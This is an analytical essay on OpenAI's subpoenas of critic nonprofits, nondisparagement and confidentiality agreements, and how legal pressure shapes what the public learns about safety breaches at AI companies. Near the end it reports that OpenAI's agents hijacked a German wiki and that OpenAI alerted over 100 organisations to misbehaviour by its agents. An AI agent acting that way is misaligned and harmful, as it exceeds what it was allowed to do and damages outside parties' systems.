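OpenAI's choice to subpoena groups that had campaigned against its restructuring is weaker evidence of intimidation than critics suggest. A company might subpoena its critics to intimidate them, but it would also do so to find out whether Musk was paying them. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI ignored people with equally plausible links to Musk who had never criticised it.

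The SB 53 request is better evidence of an improper motive, because OpenAI didn't need messages unrelated to Musk to look for his influence. OpenAI's silence after Encode objected is also better evidence, though the August ruling may explain it. If OpenAI badly wanted to know about Musk's money, it could have asked for a signed statement on that question.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's suspicion was sincere. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. The inference was bad, but it's the kind of mistake people make when they really do suspect Musk's involvement and are too quick to see signs of it.

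Lee suggested another explanation, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who always use aggressive tactics and hadn't supervised them closely. That would explain why the requests were so broad, but not why Kwon defended them after reading them in response to the public outcry. OpenAI probably did suspect Musk, and its lawyers probably also saw no reason to spare groups that were causing the company trouble. The public evidence doesn't support calling the whole exercise a pretext, but the SB 53 request is very hard to explain as an attempt to learn about Musk.

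### X Corp.'s lawsuit against a critic

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's own ruinous litigation against nonprofits critical of X. In 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed the group had broken the site's terms of service by collecting data from it, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the lawsuit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

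X's conduct was harsher than OpenAI's. X sued a group of critics over research they had published, seeking damages that could have bankrupted the group. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and it wanted documents from its critics rather than money.

But the Center could use a defence that the subpoenaed nonprofits couldn't. The judge relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, named after "strategic lawsuits against public participation". It lets someone sued over speech on a public issue ask the court to strike the claim early in the case. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has a realistic chance of success, and a defendant who wins can recover legal fees.

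California's anti-SLAPP law applies to legal claims, and a subpoena doesn't contain one. Encode was not a defendant, so it had no claim to ask a judge to strike and no automatic way to recover its legal costs. If Encode had sued OpenAI in California for abusing the court process, OpenAI could probably have used the law against Encode, because California courts generally treat steps taken in litigation as protected activity.

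## The effect on what the public learns about breaches

These pressures matter to the public mainly if they hide a breach, delay news of it, or keep out the details needed to check it. Nobody has measured how often that happens at AI companies. The evidence consists of a count of former OpenAI staff, some interviews and surveys, the nonprofits' own accounts, and several economic studies, which are the most rigorous but cover other industries.

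### Why silence is hard to count

Measuring the effect of this pressure would require knowing how many breaches insiders know about, what share they report, and what share they would report without the pressure. Outsiders see only the reports. Suppose journalists hear about five breaches one year, the companies then tighten their confidentiality rules, and journalists hear about five again the next year. The rules may have had no effect, or there may have been twice as many breaches, half of which stayed hidden.

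Even a single case is hard to prove. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person complained that outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract or because they have nothing bad to say. Another suggested that proof might be a case where someone in a position of trust says something bland about OpenAI, and it later turns out that they very likely knew something bad that the nondisparagement clause stopped them from saying but an ordinary NDA did not. That is a sensible test, but no public case seems to have met it.

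The SEC's penalties for restrictive agreements are evidence of what companies write in contracts, but they don't show how much information the public lost, because the agency doesn't have to prove that anybody stayed silent. In one batch of cases, penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1.39 million per company. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the orders made no finding that any employee had declined to talk to the agency.

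People who do speak are also unusual. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) examines whistleblowers from a range of industries. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in 40 to 80 percent of cases. Speaking up harmed the career prospects of roughly half, and four of the 30 received death threats. Because all 30 went ahead, their cases show which obstacles people face but not how many others gave up.

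### The count of former OpenAI employees

At the end of May 2024, about a week after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most former staff from their nondisparagement clauses, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* presented an incomplete list of former employees and asked anyone on it who was free of the clause to say so in a comment or an email. The aim was to find out who was still bound. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for data. Removing the notice suggests that the company has since received one. The hope was that as more former employees replied, the silence of the others would become more conspicuous.

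They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, five of whom had publicly reported being released. By their count, seven people had publicly said they weren't subject to the terms, including some, like Daniel Kokotajlo, who had never signed.

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* cites the post as saying that the agreements "had already bound over 500 former OpenAI employees for life", but the post said only that those employees may have signed.

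The figure of 500 is really an estimate of how many people had left. The post singled out at least nine former safety or policy employees as a particular concern, and three of them replied that they had never signed. If the same were true of a third of the whole list, the number of signatories would fall to about 330. Nine prominent people are far too small and unrepresentative a sample to support that estimate, but the three replies show that the list included people who hadn't signed.

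The figure of five is even less reliable as a count of people OpenAI had released. Kelsey Piper, who was in touch with many former employees, wrote that the overwhelming majority of those who got the release email made no immediate public comment, which didn't surprise her. Some may have thought the secrecy terms still applied. The count therefore mostly measured how many people were willing to post about their contracts within days of a scandal.

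Even a perfect count of people under the clause wouldn't show how many had something to say. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that people who evaluate or regulate AI companies already have a reason not to criticise one in public, since they want to look impartial. He would have been surprised if they had felt constrained in their official work. (He said he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under the clause himself until recently.)

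The most useful evidence in the thread is a comment from the former employee at METR who was never much afraid of the clause. They wrote that many researchers, including themselves, had felt unable to share criticism of AI companies with more than a few trusted people. They mainly blamed confidentiality agreements, because the best-informed criticism draws on things seen inside the company. They also blamed researchers' wish to be neutral experts and companies' informal power. A company could, for example, lose interest in a joint project or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. In their view, the nondisparagement clause wasn't among the main causes. If that's right, releasing everyone from it would produce more opinions about OpenAI but not much more news about breaches. This is one person's view, but it fits the wording of the contracts.

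### What AI workers say about raising concerns

AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies, a large share of whom did not know about or understand their employer's internal system for reporting concerns. At least one former insider said managers automatically found out if someone took the training on that system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one employee wrote of the reporting procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another, also quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

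AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and because it campaigns for whistleblowers, people who have had a bad experience are more likely to talk to it. Its findings are good evidence that these fears exist but don't reliably show how common they are. The companies have also changed some of their policies since. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI updated its complaints procedure after Anthropic took similar steps. A clearer policy should help staff who don't know where to go, though it will do less for those who suspect a trap.

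AIWI has also designed a larger survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what holds them back and which channels they would use. The results do not seem to be public. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI checks that they are genuine partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. This should make it easier for frightened staff to take part, but respondents are still volunteers, so the percentages won't represent the whole workforce.

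*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which 82 percent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings. "AI workers" is a broad label that can include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. More importantly, they kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. No NDA stops an engineer from objecting in a meeting with her own colleagues, so the figure mostly measures ordinary social pressure, which would exist even without these contracts. Their silence still affects what the public learns, because if nobody objects to skipping a test, the minutes contain no objection for a regulator or a court to find later.

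There is very little testimony about what happened inside OpenAI after it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News, the three wrote that they feared communication about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out. The researchers no longer worked there, so they couldn't see how their former colleagues behaved, though they presumably still had friends at the company. No current employee seems to have said publicly that the dismissals made them keep a concern to themselves, but anyone who felt that way would be unlikely to say so.

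OpenAI could help clarify this by publishing monthly totals of reports made through the anonymous internal channel that California law requires it to run. It presumably knows whether reports fell after the news broke on 1 October, and the totals would reveal no trade secrets. They would be better than guesses, though hard to interpret because the many incidents involving its agents that autumn gave staff more to report.

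### What the subpoenas cost the nonprofits

The clearest harm on record is to The Midas Project. After OpenAI subpoenaed the group, Tyler Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached turned him down. According to Field, at least one insurer said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable, and that's another way of constraining speech," Johnston said.

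His account is the only source for this, and some of the insurers may have refused for other reasons, since a one-person group that investigates very rich companies is unattractive to insure. But being uninsured makes any later dispute more dangerous. The group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, and a $48,000 legal bill would use up about two-thirds of that. Johnston might reasonably decide to leave out an accurate but risky paragraph about another company that has never sent him a legal demand.

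The direct legal costs are less well documented. James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that a group would face large legal fees whether it searched its records and complied or resisted in court. Encode avoided these fees because its lawyers worked for free. The other groups haven't published their bills.

Nobody seems to have recorded the staff time either. Suppose, for illustration, that the subpoena took three weeks of Johnston's time, including finding a lawyer, comparing notes with other recipients and looking for insurance. He was The Midas Project's only employee, so that would be about 6 percent of its staff time for the year. Encode received its subpoena in August 2025, when its three staff were working on the final weeks of the SB 53 campaign.

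Exposing sources would probably do the most to reduce what the public learns about breaches. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, and the files on The Midas Project's open letter included private information about the people who signed it. Full compliance would have given all of this to OpenAI. A message to Johnston from a former employee still under an NDA might have given the company the proof it needed to sue.

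OpenAI doesn't appear to have obtained much of this material, and there is no public report of a source whom the subpoenas exposed or frightened off. Grimmelmann's view that they would be chilling was a prediction, though a plausible one. Before August 2025, a nonprofit could promise confidentiality and usually expect to keep that promise. Now a careful source would want to know whether the group could afford to fight a subpoena. Ines might go instead to a large newspaper, which has its own lawyers and, in many states, the protection of a law that shields journalists' sources. The public would still hear about the skipped test, but perhaps from a reporter with less time than Johnston to spend on how biology tests work.

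### When states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence that contracts keep information from the public comes from three state laws, which California, New Jersey and Illinois passed after the #MeToo movement. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. They stopped employers from using contracts to hide discrimination, harassment and retaliation at work, and California's also covered any other unlawful act in the workplace. Other states did nothing comparable at the time, so economists could compare them with these three.

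Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used reviews that workers had posted about their employers on the website Glassdoor. (They use "NDA" to cover nondisparagement clauses as well, because companies often combine the two.) Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Say the average rating drops from 3.5 stars to 3.3 in California, and from 3.5 to 3.45 in states with no new law. The estimated effect of the law is then

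(3.3 − 3.5) − (3.45 − 3.5) = −0.15 stars

These ratings are invented. Sockin and colleagues also compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rare, since a law about NDAs should have the most effect where many people have signed one.

The study found that the laws lowered ratings by about 5 percent in an industry with average NDA use. The section of each review on a job's drawbacks grew 8 percent longer, and descriptions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent. Reviewers also became 20 percent less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title. The version later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives a drop in ratings of about 6 percent and a rise in mentions of harassment of 24 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

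Sockin and colleagues think reviews got worse because people were reporting more, not because workplaces had become worse. Two details support this explanation. The section on a job's good points didn't get any shorter, and reviewers revealed more about themselves while complaining more, which would be odd unless they had become less afraid of retaliation. Between 20 and 30 percent of the effect could come from news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed, rather than from the laws themselves.

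*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) studied how the same laws affected business press coverage of 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, companies based in the three states got about 0.25 more articles per quarter than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly 6 percent on the average of 3.9. The extra articles were mostly negative and dealt with legal trouble, crime and social responsibility. More of them cited employees or anonymous sources. Financial news, which the laws didn't affect, stayed the same.

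*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, examines reports to the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It finds that OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose significantly at facilities in states that restricted NDAs.

| Study | What increased after the laws | Rough equivalent at an AI company |
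|---|---|---|
| Sockin and colleagues | Negative reviews on Glassdoor | An anonymous post about how managers treat staff |
| Holstead and colleagues | Negative articles that cite employees | A leak to a reporter about a skipped test |
| Cheng and colleagues | OSHA inspections after a tip | A report to California's Attorney General |

Together, the studies are good evidence that broad confidentiality terms affect what people disclose. The effect might be larger at AI companies, because NDAs are most common in professional, scientific and technical services, where they cover 70 percent of workers, compared with 57 percent overall. AI staff may also have far more money at stake than the average Glassdoor reviewer.

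But we can't assume the effect would be the same size at AI companies. The laws still let companies protect trade secrets, and much of the evidence about a breach at an AI company is a trade secret or close to one. The laws also only freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, and until SB 53 took effect in 2026, skipping a promised safety test usually wasn't unlawful.

The biggest difficulty is that California's law already applied to the AI companies based there. OpenAI, which was in San Francisco throughout, still asked departing staff to sign its release until May 2024. Any extra candour the 2019 law produced about harassment or discrimination has presumably existed among AI staff for years. The information their contracts still protect is largely of a kind that the three studies couldn't test.

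Holstead and colleagues also found that the increase in non-financial news came from companies with many employees. A leak is harder to trace in a large workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic are now large enough for this to apply, but only a handful of people may know about a breach, and a law that narrows the NDA doesn't make those people harder to identify.

### People who spoke anyway

Much evidence also suggests that pressure doesn't work very well. OpenAI's exit agreements became a scandal because of their secrecy, and the company then withdrew most of the nondisparagement clauses and published its whistleblowing policy. California enacted SB 53 less than two months after OpenAI demanded Encode's documents about it. The Midas Project was still publishing in October 2026, more than a year after its subpoena. OpenAI's subpoenas also made Johnston and Nathan Calvin far more widely known.

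The attention the subpoenas drew wasn't all useful. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that people ended up with "a story about the subpoenas" rather than one about the restructuring. It's also unclear how much the 2024 scandal contributed to SB 53. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing the law in one passage but calls the direct link unknown in another.

However, publicity can encourage other people to report. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that after OSHA issued a press release about a facility that had broken safety rules, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby facilities in the same industry. The effect was stronger if the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. Those workers read about a regulator acting on a violation, whereas an AI researcher in October 2026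 read that OpenAI had dismissed three colleagues and that no law seemed to protect them, which could easily discourage reporting.

Insiders were vocal in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning about extinction, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. But neither case shows how insiders behaved once they knew about OpenAI's dismissals, because that news broke on 1 October, the day before Curi's article came out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is better evidence. By 24 November, nearly eight weeks after the news, Mills had more than two dozen sources. The dismissals clearly hadn't silenced everyone, although more people might have spoken to her without them.

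Many of those who resisted had an advantage that others lack. Encode found free lawyers, and Coxon had no vested equity at Anthropic. Kokotajlo is the main exception, because he refused to sign even though he risked losing about $2 million, by AIWI's estimate. One such refusal in several hundred departures suggests that the pressure works on most people.

On the other hand, the public often needs only one person to talk. Suppose n people know about a breach and each independently has a chance q of disclosing it. The chance that it comes out is

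1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose, using invented figures, that legal pressure halves q, each person's chance of disclosing a breach they know about, from 10 percent to 5 percent. If 40 people know, the chance that the public finds out falls from 98.5 percent to 87 percent, so it probably still will. If only the six people on Ines's team know, the chance falls from 47 percent to 26 percent. The pressure therefore makes little difference when many people know about a breach and a large difference when few do. This calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but colleagues influence each other, so a frightened team may all stay silent.

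This may be why so much of what insiders said in 2026 was general. If hundreds of employees tell a reporter that the newest models are too dangerous to release, none of them will stand out. Those warnings are valuable, but they are mostly opinions about risk. A regulator would need to know which commitment a company broke and when, and the warnings rarely include that.

OpenAI released its former staff from the nondisparagement clause in May 2024. If the clause had been holding people back, more of them should have spoken afterwards. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed the *Right to Warn* letter within two weeks, and twelve former employees tried to join Musk's case the following April. Both fit that prediction, but press interest in OpenAI also jumped in May 2024, and its best-known safety researchers had just resigned, which could also explain why people spoke. A better test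 would count public criticism by former OpenAI employees before and after the release, and compare it with criticism by people who left Google or Meta over the same period. Nobody seems to have done this, though most of the data is public.

### Delay, lost detail and complete silence

Pressure can limit what the public learns even when it doesn't silence someone completely. If Ines speaks a year late, people may have used an untested model for that year. If she speaks on time but leaves out which test her managers skipped, the company can deny her claim and nobody can check it.

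The best-documented delay is OpenAI's months of reported silence about the German wiki that its agents hijacked. Fortune was covering the story by 7 September 2026. Nolan writes that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Nothing public shows that a contract or a threat kept staff quiet about the wiki. OpenAI chose not to tell anyone, and no employee who knew went public. The employees' reasons might include fear, loyalty or thinking it wasn't important.

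The loss of detail in public accounts is easier to link to fear of the employer. In April 2025, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. Ines saw something similar. The report was public and specific enough to be alarming, but outsiders couldn't question its sources, and a regulator who wanted to follow it up would have had to find them first.

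AIWI lists 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, against six with named whistleblowers, and concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing named disclosure. The comparison isn't fair, because the named cases go back years and include people from Facebook and Tesla. Even so, 73 percent of AIWI's 22 cases are anonymous, compared with 13 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri's 30 cases.

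Anonymous sources have to be vague, and those at OpenAI may have to be vaguer than before. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news stories with internal records and work out who had seen the information. Suppose 400 people at Ines's company know that testing has become shorter, 30 know which model it affected, and six know that nobody ran the biology test on the final version. Each detail she adds makes her story easier to confirm but also makes her easier to identify, so she might sensibly say only that testing has become shorter.

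Outsiders can't date a case of complete silence about a breach, because any case they can date has already come out. The nearest example is OpenAI's exit terms, though these were a means of pressure and not themselves a broken safety promise. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing staff to sign secret, lifelong nondisparagement agreements since at least 2017. It added the threat to vested equity in 2019, and the public learned of the arrangement only in May 2024. Any breaches that no insider has ever mentioned are most likely to surface when someone with legal power searches a company's records. California's Attorney General has demanded documents from OpenAI, which may include warnings that staff never took outside the company.
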